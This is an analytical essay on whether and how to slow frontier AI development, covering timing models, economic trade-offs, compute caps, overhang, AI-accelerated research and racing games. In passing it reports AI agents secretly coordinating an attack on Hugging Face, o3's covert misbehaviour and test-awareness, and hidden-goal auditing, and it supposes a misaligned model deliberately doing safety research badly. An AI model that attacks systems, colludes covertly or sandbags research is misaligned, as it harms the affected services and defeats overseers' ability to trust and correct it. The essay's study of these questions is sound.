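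He went further over the next few days. In a phone call broadcast at a conference on 14 September, he told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots were not going to take over the world. On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president with a high IQ. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". That argument is hard to reconcile with Sacks's complaint, because the same rules can't both ruin the leading companies and secure their dominance.

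Other Republicans were more open to safeguards. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, called Amodei's steps "actually pretty sensible moves", according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’* (2026), and House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails". The administration objected most clearly to slowing down, but Hassett spoke favourably of letting independent observers examine the models.

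Sacks replied to Amodei that if a company's unreleased models were frightening enough, it should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that the companies already faced huge liability for a damaging cyberattack, so their motives were not purely altruistic. Huang considers the risks overblown, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

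The events of 2026 partly support Sacks. OpenAI paused training of Astra for a little more than two weeks, as The Indian Express reported, and Anthropic postponed a training run, though no law required either delay. But these delays were short, and companies have stronger reasons to avoid long ones. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Liability helps, but Askell and colleagues pointed out that it helps less with the largest catastrophes.

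Trump's argument counts against both a halt and pacing if they bind only American companies. It is weaker against the modest slowdown some supporters want. Dean Ball, the OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", according to a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). A lead over China also does not guarantee control of the technology, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one of the leading American companies.

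## Whether the added time is worth its cost

Even a slowdown that bound every country equally would make people wait longer for any benefits of advanced AI. The largest loss may be medical. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of everyone alive. If advanced AI could cure disease and ageing, a year's delay would mean roughly that many preventable deaths. But the same delay might also make AI less likely to kill everyone.

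### How much safety must a year buy?

Suppose advanced AI would prevent all deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. A year's delay would then mean the deaths of 0.75% of the people alive. To save as many lives as it loses, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%.

Strictly, the cut in risk can be slightly smaller, because a launch that killed everyone would also have killed the people who died waiting. The break-even cut is about 0.68 percentage points if the risk is near 10%, and 0.38 points if it is near 50%. The table omits this adjustment and varies the other assumptions.

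| Assumptions | Cut in extinction risk that pays for a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths, and only people alive now count | 0.75 percentage points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| AI prevents all deaths, but a year's delay adds 0.5 points of extinction risk from other causes | 1.25 points |
| Future generations count as much as people alive now | Less than 0.0000001 points |
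| Future generations count, and delay adds 0.5 points of other risk | Just over 0.5 points |

Delay also does less harm if AI brings only ordinary medical progress. If a cure gives a dying patient ten more years, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from each person, delay breaks even if it cuts extinction risk by about 0.19 percentage points.

These numbers are small compared with some estimates of the danger. For someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes only about a fifteenth of that risk. But someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% can't justify the year on the first row's assumptions, because the delay would have to remove 0.75 percentage points. People who doubt the danger because they doubt that AI will be very powerful should also expect fewer cures from it, so they should expect to lose less by waiting. Delay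 looks worst to people who expect AI to be both extremely powerful and almost certainly safe.

### If future generations count

The tiny figure in the table comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which starts with a seemingly overwhelming argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10^10 people around each star, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose 10^23 possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If it could run human minds on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

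Bostrom nonetheless concluded that anyone who wants the largest total of worthwhile lives should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically delay technology only by years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He thought the same conclusion would hold for people who also value things other than happiness, or who discount the future somewhat.

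Delay can still reduce safety overall. If waiting a year adds half a percentage point of risk from war or engineered diseases, it must remove more than half a point of risk from AI to be worthwhile, no matter how many future people are counted. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the dangers that build up during a wait against the one-time danger of launching superintelligence. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

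Many philosophers also reject the premise that possible people count like this. On a *person-affecting* view, our duties are to people who exist or will exist, and nobody loses anything by never being born. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people who hold this view should still regard extinction as a terrible disaster, but one they could compare with poverty or disease. If some people alive today might live to see an enormously better future, the same view gives a reason for speed, because they could die of old age before it arrives. They could also die in a catastrophe, so the view requires balancing the two risks.

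### If only people alive now count

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom weighs the benefits of delaying AI against the harms. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation.

His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

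(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

Since people can also launch later, his second model asks how long they should wait. Each person has a yearly chance m₀ of dying before the launch and a much smaller chance m₁ after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

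t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. In words, people should keep waiting while another year removes more danger from the launch than it adds in deaths beforehand. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% (one in 40) and m₁ at about 0.07% (one in 1,400).

If the risk starts at 20% and researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105. The bracket comes to 1.07, its logarithm is 0.07, and the best wait is about eight months. The table shows this and other results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

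| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are mostly short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits occur when research moves at an intermediate speed and the initial risk is high.

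These results depend heavily on the 2.5% death rate, which is more than three times the real rate of 0.75%. Bostrom's rate is higher because he spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people die late in life. Using 0.75% in the same formula lengthens the best wait in the example from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, but that rate would not come near 2.5% within a decade. Under his other assumptions, a more realistic pattern of deaths supports a much longer delay than his table does.

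The best wait also depends on how people value the future. In the table, the best choice for a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year is to launch now. If people discount future years by 3% annually, the best wait becomes 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch now. The best date is earlier for old, sick and poor people, who have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the wait.

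In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position AI accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. He has a personal stake in Bostrom's calculation because he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom acknowledges that the models don't imply any particular policy, and that choosing the best date would require looking at factors he left out. The largest is future generations, and anyone who gives them substantial weight should want a longer wait than Bostrom's tables show, unless waiting is itself dangerous.

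### What economists add

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk people should accept for the sake of wealth. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by a fraction g each year it runs, but has a yearly chance δ of ending humanity. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the cost is 6% and people should run it. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and they should shut it down at once.

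Even in the first case they should stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. How soon depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer, which economists represent with γ. If γ is 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

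In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction comes only once, at the start. With γ at 2, people should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction in return for 10% annual growth, and only 7.1% in return for infinite wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limits rise to 29% and 30%. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", whereas each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. If he is right, rich countries have little reason to risk extinction for economic growth, and the case for moving quickly depends on medical advances that extend life.

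Giving more weight to the future lowers the 7.1% limit to 3.1%, because there is more to lose, but raises the 30% limit to 91%, because every later generation would also live twice as long. The higher limit need not contradict *Astronomical Waste*, because Jones compares using AI with never using it, while a delay would deprive future generations of only a few years of its benefits. Someone could accept a 20% risk rather than give up AI for ever, and still choose to wait a year if that reduced the risk to 10%.

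Jones acknowledges that safety research could make a delay worthwhile, but he leaves it out of his models. Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's work includes decisions about pausing. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version, pausing is better than not pausing in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people consider the first worse, and they should accept less risk than he calculates.

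Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a different benefit of waiting, which is that people learn whether a technology is dangerous. In their model, each sector of the economy decides when to switch from an old technology to a new one. A disaster may be coming that would reveal the new technology to be harmful, and a sector that has switched by then may be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when

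αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output today. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster:

- μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive.
- η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.
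- The square brackets contain the value of what a trapped sector would lose. Here δ is the damage the new technology does after a disaster, g_N and g_O are the two technologies' growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors should switch. Surprisingly, a faster-growing technology should often spread more slowly. For example, let Q_O be 1, Q_N 1.2, α 1, δ 1.5, λ 10%, η 50%, ρ 5% and g_O 1%. A sector should then adopt the new technology once μ is below 7.3% if the technology grows by 3% a year, but should wait until μ is below 4.7% if it grows by 4%. Faster growth also makes the harm after a disaster grow faster, while a short delay takes away little of a very large future benefit. The abstract of the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* limits this result to cases where the damage is large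 and proportional to the technology's productivity.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors use the technology. If people discover most dangers through use, as Belrose argues engineers do, they would learn less by holding back. Their model is also about adoption, so it supports a gradual rollout more directly than a halt to training.

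### What researchers would do with the time

A delay reduces risk only if people use it well. Some of the alignment and testing work that Amodei has in mind has to happen in sequence. A team trains a model, watches how it behaves, finds a fault, designs a remedy and trains again, and it can't plan the next experiment until it sees the results of the last one. Other work, such as attacking a model in thousands of ways to see what breaks its safeguards, goes faster with more people.

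Suppose a research programme would take one team four years, and half the work can be divided. Ten teams would finish in 2.2 years, and a thousand teams would still need just over two. If 90% of the work could be divided, ten teams would finish in about nine months. Hiring people, or moving chips from capabilities research to safety research, speeds up divisible work and sacrifices less than delaying AI, so added time is most valuable for work that can't be divided.

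Some evidence comes from an exercise in which one team hides a goal in a model and other teams look for it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers ran it with four teams. Three found the goal, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. That July, Anthropic reported that a single AI agent succeeded at a similar task 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. AI can therefore do some safety research, and using many agents improves results on this kind of task.

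Remedies can also improve quickly, at least in tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a new training method cut the rate of covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the retrained model recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Ten months later, other OpenAI agents secretly coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

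We can't work out from these results what share of the extinction risk researchers remove each year, and nobody has a good way to measure it. In Bostrom's table, the best wait depends heavily on that share. With an initial risk of 20%, the best wait is zero if researchers remove 1% of the risk a year and 2.6 years if they remove half.

AI labour could speed up safety research, but a model that can do safety research can usually help with capabilities research too. If it speeds up both equally, safety research doesn't catch up. A rule like Amodei's waiting period, which restricts only capabilities work, would help if people could trust the models' safety research. But a misaligned model might deliberately do that research badly, so people would have to check it at human speed.

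### Early or late?

Companies and governments can probably sustain only a limited amount of delay, so they have to decide when to use it. Bostrom argues for waiting until developers have a system ready to become AGI, because researchers can then study that system instead of its weaker predecessors and use its abilities in their work. He assumes they would reduce risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, after which progress would slow further.

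Under these assumptions, a pause of between a few months and a little over a year is often best. It can even be worth hurrying to AGI before the pause, and Bostrom's advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI would normally arrive in five years, with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until then. People would do best to reach AGI immediately, if they could, and then pause for 1.3 years.

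Suppose the risk is 20% and people can delay AGI by at most six months. At Bostrom's rates, delaying now, when the risk falls by 5% a year, would lower it by about half a percentage point, while delaying just after AGI becomes possible would lower it by nearly seven points. The later delay is therefore better unless the chance of actually getting it is below about 7%. Bostrom chose these rates to represent a plausible pattern and did not measure them.

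There are good reasons to doubt that a delay late in development would happen. Developers may recognise the dangerous stage too late, and a model that can speed up AI research will be most valuable just when they are supposed to stop using it. Training inspectors and doing research that has to happen in sequence also benefit from an early start. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse the next one.

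In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research matches plans to how much delay is politically possible.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| **B** | The US government, which makes extending American companies' lead a top priority | One to three years |
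| **C** | The leading company, which spends much of its lead on safety | Two to nine months |
| **D** | A small group of employees at a company that doesn't take the danger very seriously | Very little |

The plans suggest that the best time to slow down depends on how much delay is possible. With ten years, people can begin before AI automates most research and spread the most dangerous stage over many small steps, but with only a few months, they should save nearly all of the time for that stage. The voluntary delays of 2026 have lasted weeks, which is closer to Plan C than to Plan B. A company with so little time uses up some of it if it delays a model that is neither dangerous nor especially informative.

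Amodei's waiting period is a compromise between early and late delay. It applies to every much stronger model, so some of the delay would come at the dangerous stage even if nobody recognised that stage in time. Bostrom's last model supports letting test results decide how long to wait. In one of its scenarios, people who respond to test results wait an average of three years instead of one and a half, and the average risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, good results let them launch about two years sooner, at a slightly higher risk. Those gains depend on decision-makers being willing to wait when a test fails, even if they have a product ready to sell.

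## Whether limits would actually delay powerful AI

A real limit usually restricts one source of progress while the others continue, so a year-long limit would probably delay powerful AI by less than a year, and perhaps hardly at all. Bostrom's calculations, by contrast, treat a year of waiting as a full year's delay.

### How a cap on training leaks

The size of the loss depends mainly on how fast chips and algorithms improve. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite an estimate that the compute in frontier training runs grows four to five times a year. From their own data, they calculate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient. With compute growing 4.5 times a year, a law that froze the largest training runs at their present size for one year would work like this:

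1. Algorithms keep improving. After a year, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 3.5 times as much compute at the start.
2. Companies keep buying chips. After a year they own enough for a run 4.5 times as large, but may not use them for one. This unused capacity is the overhang.
3. The cap ends, and companies start runs 4.5 times as large with the better algorithms. When those runs finish, the models are about as capable as they would have been without the cap.

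The two kinds of progress multiply, so their logarithms add. If compute grows h-fold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows a-fold, then on the day the cap lifts AI is behind schedule by

ln h / (ln h + ln a) years

which is 1.50/2.76, or about six and a half months. That fits a guess in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* that software drove about half of AI progress over five years.

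The estimate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from about a twofold to a 37-fold improvement each year. The table shows how the delay changes across that range and if investment falls during the cap. A delay counts as lasting if it remains after companies have trained the largest models their chips allow.

| | Algorithms improve 2-fold a year | 3.5-fold | 37-fold |
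|---|---|---|---|
| **Delay on the day the cap lifts** | 8.2 months | 6.5 months | 3.5 months |
| **Lasting delay if chip stocks grew 4.5-fold as usual** | None | None | None |
| **Lasting delay if chip stocks only doubled** | 4.4 months | 3.5 months | 1.9 months |
| **Lasting delay if chip stocks did not grow** | 8.2 months | 6.5 months | 3.5 months |

Falling investment would probably also drive away some researchers. If chip stocks only doubled and half of the algorithmic progress were also lost, the lasting delay in the middle column would be 6.3 months instead of 3.5.

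### Would companies catch up?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that overhang makes a pause less helpful than it seems from the stronger claim, which some people make, that overhang makes a pause harmful. The table supports only the weaker claim, since no cap in it makes AI arrive sooner. To show that a pause does harm, an opponent has to argue that a sudden jump afterwards is more dangerous than steady progress. A jump might be more dangerous, since researchers would have less time to study the newest models and society would have less time to get used to them.

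But development without a pause can also produce a jump. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which the world already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody works out how to build one. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* similarly points out that once a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run large numbers of copies. The model might also find much more efficient algorithms. A data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so there is plenty of room to improve efficiency.

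AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no good example of overhang in several hundred graphs. Such an example would show a steady trend, an interruption caused by war or regulation, and then a rapid return to the trend.

The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963, while engineers were developing jet engines for aircraft. Then a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds climbed very quickly for two years before stalling again just short of the old trend. A comment in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* adds that something similar may have happened to the US navy between the world wars, though not to the navies of the other great powers.

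AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors move their money elsewhere, and students choose other careers. Since AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, a ban would also slow improvements in chips.

These reasons apply better to a ban on AI research than to a cap on training runs. Under a cap, companies could still sell their existing models and would need chips to run them. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* expects demand for existing models to keep growing during a pause. A cap would also let weaker companies draw level with the leaders, which could attract new investors. The historical search is useful evidence against assuming a full catch-up, but it does not report how many of the graphs contained an interruption of the right kind. Under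 a cap, chip stocks would probably grow more slowly than usual but not stop growing, which fits the third row of the table.

### If computing power grows more slowly

A limit could also slow the growth of computing power for many years. Whitfill and colleagues model this with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their model has two equations:

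Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms, and E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test new ideas. In the second equation, β is how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ is how much running more experiments helps. Algorithms therefore improve only as fast as companies can afford to run experiments.

If training and experimental compute grow together, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to theirs, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. They do not consider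 this decisive, partly because the gains seemed to level off at the top of the range.

One projection uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which the growth of its compute slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. AI that can complete them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth has slowed. If more compute also brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

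For OpenAI, the paper quotes an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. If a law froze the size of training runs but let experimental compute grow as before, the horizon would keep growing at 0.95/1.95, or 49%, of its normal rate. Freezing all compute for research and development would gradually reduce growth towards zero. A cap on large training runs alone would therefore slow progress much less than it appears to, even if AI contributes nothing to its own development.

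The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems doing research could keep progress going without more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute reduced progress by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not add AI researchers, whose number could grow much faster. METR's paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that AI would take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts are also a year old, and METR has since found much faster progress.

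### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR judged that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Before reaching that judgment, its researchers spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and interviewed about 15 employees.

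The table compares that judgement with other estimates. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range across methods and the figure that includes other companies' models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports the figure from Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5.

| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| **METR's overall judgement** | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
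| **Anthropic's index of benchmark scores** | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| **Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks** | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| **With other companies' models included** | 1.4 times |
| **Haiku 5.5 system card** | 1.7 times |

Most of these figures point to some acceleration, but its size is uncertain. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said publishing exactly what drives the acceleration could give others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown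 calls, research group says*.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share is below half. He points out that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

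software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a company can double its pace with 3.5 times as much labour and the same compute, or with twice as much of both. If Anthropic also expanded its experimental compute, a smaller labour contribution from AI would explain the same acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out such an expansion, because experiments use separate compute.

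Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Even if they were right, software progress on the same compute would speed up only 3.9-fold under Greenblatt's formula. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

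Anthropic also reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but that does not necessarily mean they were doing eight times as much research. If researchers spent half their time coding and half on work that AI does not speed up, such as deciding what to try next, even instant coding would only double their output, as noted in a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa.

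AI has very likely begun to speed up its own development at Anthropic, though mostly by assisting people. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR saw no clear barrier to further progress within 12 months, but was not confident about this.

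Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That is a reason to distrust forecasts that progress will stay slow, but one doubling in a year does not show that another will follow.

### When each model helps to build the next

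Suppose the next generation of models takes 120 days to build, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Six generations would take

120 + 60 + 30 + 15 + 7.5 + 3.75 = 236 days

No matter how many more generations followed, the total would never reach 240 days, and the seventh and all later ones would together take less than four days. But training takes time and chips are limited, so the time per generation could not keep shrinking forever. Many generations could still pass before people had properly tested one of them.

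Whether generations would shrink like this depends on how much each improvement helps researchers find the next. The labour version of Whitfill and colleagues' model allows a rough check. Its equation for algorithms is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

where L is research labour and α, which they put at about 0.67 for OpenAI, is its share in producing new ideas. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. Progress then accelerates only if α × λ/β is above 1. With their numbers it is 0.64, so progress would slow down. It would accelerate if each doubling of efficiency also made the AI researchers better, so that together they did more than about three times as much useful work. Nobody has measured this well enough to say which will happen.

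A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would protect against the faster outcome. If developers have to wait before using each model to help build the next, and can't start on the next without it, six generations take at least six waiting periods. The table adds these periods to the example above.

| Wait for each model | Minimum for any six generations | First six in the example | Next six |
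|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | No minimum | 236 days | 4 days |
| **14 days** | 84 days | 320 days | 88 days |
| **60 days** | 360 days | 596 days | 364 days |
| **90 days** | 540 days | 776 days | 544 days |

The effect is small while generations take months and very large once they take days. Häggström used the same multiplication to attack Anthropic's 14-day rule. He supposed that six more generations would carry AI beyond the company's control, and that no progress happened during the waits. The rule would then give humanity 84 more days, which he called so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate, in which case the delay would be even shorter.

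His assumption that work stops during a wait is too favorable to Anthropic, because in practice people and older models would keep working. If the older model did capabilities research at 80% of the new one's speed, a 14-day wait would lose only 2.8 days of work, or 17 days over six generations. Over the same six generations, 60-day waits would lose 72 days and 90-day waits 108. But if the older model worked at only a tenth of the new one's speed, the total losses for 14-, 60- and 90-day waits would be 76, 324 and 486 days. A waiting period therefore delays AI most when each model is much better at research than the last.

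The Indian Express reports that training runs for three unreleased Anthropic models ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. A 14-day wait would fit easily between models a month or two apart, but a 60- or 90-day wait could still be running when the next model was finished. The longer wait would have kept each model from helping much with its immediate successor, though the company might still have finished the successor on schedule with help from older models.

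Small-scale experiments could also continue during the wait, and their results would be ready when it ended. The rule is also imprecise. Anthropic's version covers models that advance the frontier, so the company has to decide which models do. The wait starts when training ends, which leaves open whether researchers could use a partly trained model before then. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as capabilities work and what as safety work. The distinction is often unclear, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for research. An embedded evaluator could check these decisions, but would need a clear rule to apply.

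### Which limits leak most

Limits on release would do the least to delay powerful AI, because developers can still use unreleased models internally. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased. A ban on sales would slow development only indirectly, by reducing revenue and therefore spending on chips. Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times, it has also delayed the full internal deployment of one. The internal delay is more likely to slow its research than the pause on release.

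| Limit | What could continue | When it would delay AI most |
|---|---|---|
| **Release only** | Training, internal use and AI-assisted research | If lost sales reduced investment |
| **Use of new models in AI research** | Training, human research and work by older models | If each model were a far better researcher than the last |
| **Size of training runs** | Better algorithms, small experiments and chip purchases | If investment also fell |
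| **All compute for research and development** | Work that needs few experiments | If progress depended mainly on compute |
| **Measured capability** | Chip purchases, research below the limit, and abilities the tests miss | If the tests measured the abilities that matter |

In principle, a limit on measured capability is the hardest kind to evade, because a company cannot get round it with a more efficient algorithm. In practice, its effectiveness depends on the measure, and Pachocki's perplexity limit would miss gains from reinforcement learning. Companies could also collect chips and develop better methods while they waited at the limit, then make a sudden jump in capability when developers agreed to raise it. Raising the limit in small steps would make that increase more gradual.

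Caps on compute are easier to define. Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours restricting all the compute companies use for research and development. Such a cap would cover the small experiments that a limit on training runs would miss, but inspectors would have to know what companies were doing with all their chips, not just look for very large runs.

How well such a cap would work depends on whether the bottleneck in AI research is compute or good researchers. If it is compute, the cap could slow progress even with plenty of AI researchers, and a waiting period would add little. If AI researchers can make fast progress with few experiments, the cap would be much less effective and a long waiting period would matter more. The evidence from Anthropic is compatible with either case, so a government that wanted a dependable delay would have reason to use both measures.

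## Whether rival companies can slow down together

No law imposes a compute cap or a waiting period, so for now any limit on all frontier developers depends on companies that compete with one another. A company that slows down gives up sales and part of its lead in return for some safety. How much safety it expects to gain largely determines whether it will slow down and whether it needs its rivals to do the same.

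### When caution pays

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or fast. If speed carries no danger, one developer's payoffs might look like this:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **You are careful** | 10 | 4 |
| **You are fast** | 12 | 8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast and get 8, although each would have got 10 if both had been careful.

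Now suppose each fast developer has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Expected payoffs fall by 25% if one developer is fast and by about 44% if both are.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **You are careful** | 10 | 3 |
| **You are fast** | 9 | 4.5 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each developer does best by copying its rival. Neither gains by speeding up if both are careful, or by slowing down alone if both are fast. A developer should be careful only if it is at least 60% sure that its rival will be.

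With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once both developers think each fast developer has more than a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. Above 50%, caution is best whatever the rival does. As in Grace's game, a larger loss makes caution easier to sustain. If developers count a catastrophe as a loss of 20 units, the thresholds fall to about 6% and 14%.

The developers also have to agree about the danger. Suppose one believes it is 25% and the other believes it is 5%. The sceptic will go fast whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival, it expects 11.4 from going fast and 10 from being careful, and against a fast rival, it expects 7.2 and 3.8. The worried developer can predict this, so it expects 3 from being careful and 4.5 from going fast, and it goes fast too. One sceptical company can therefore make everyone race, which is why it matters that Mark Zuckerberg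 sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

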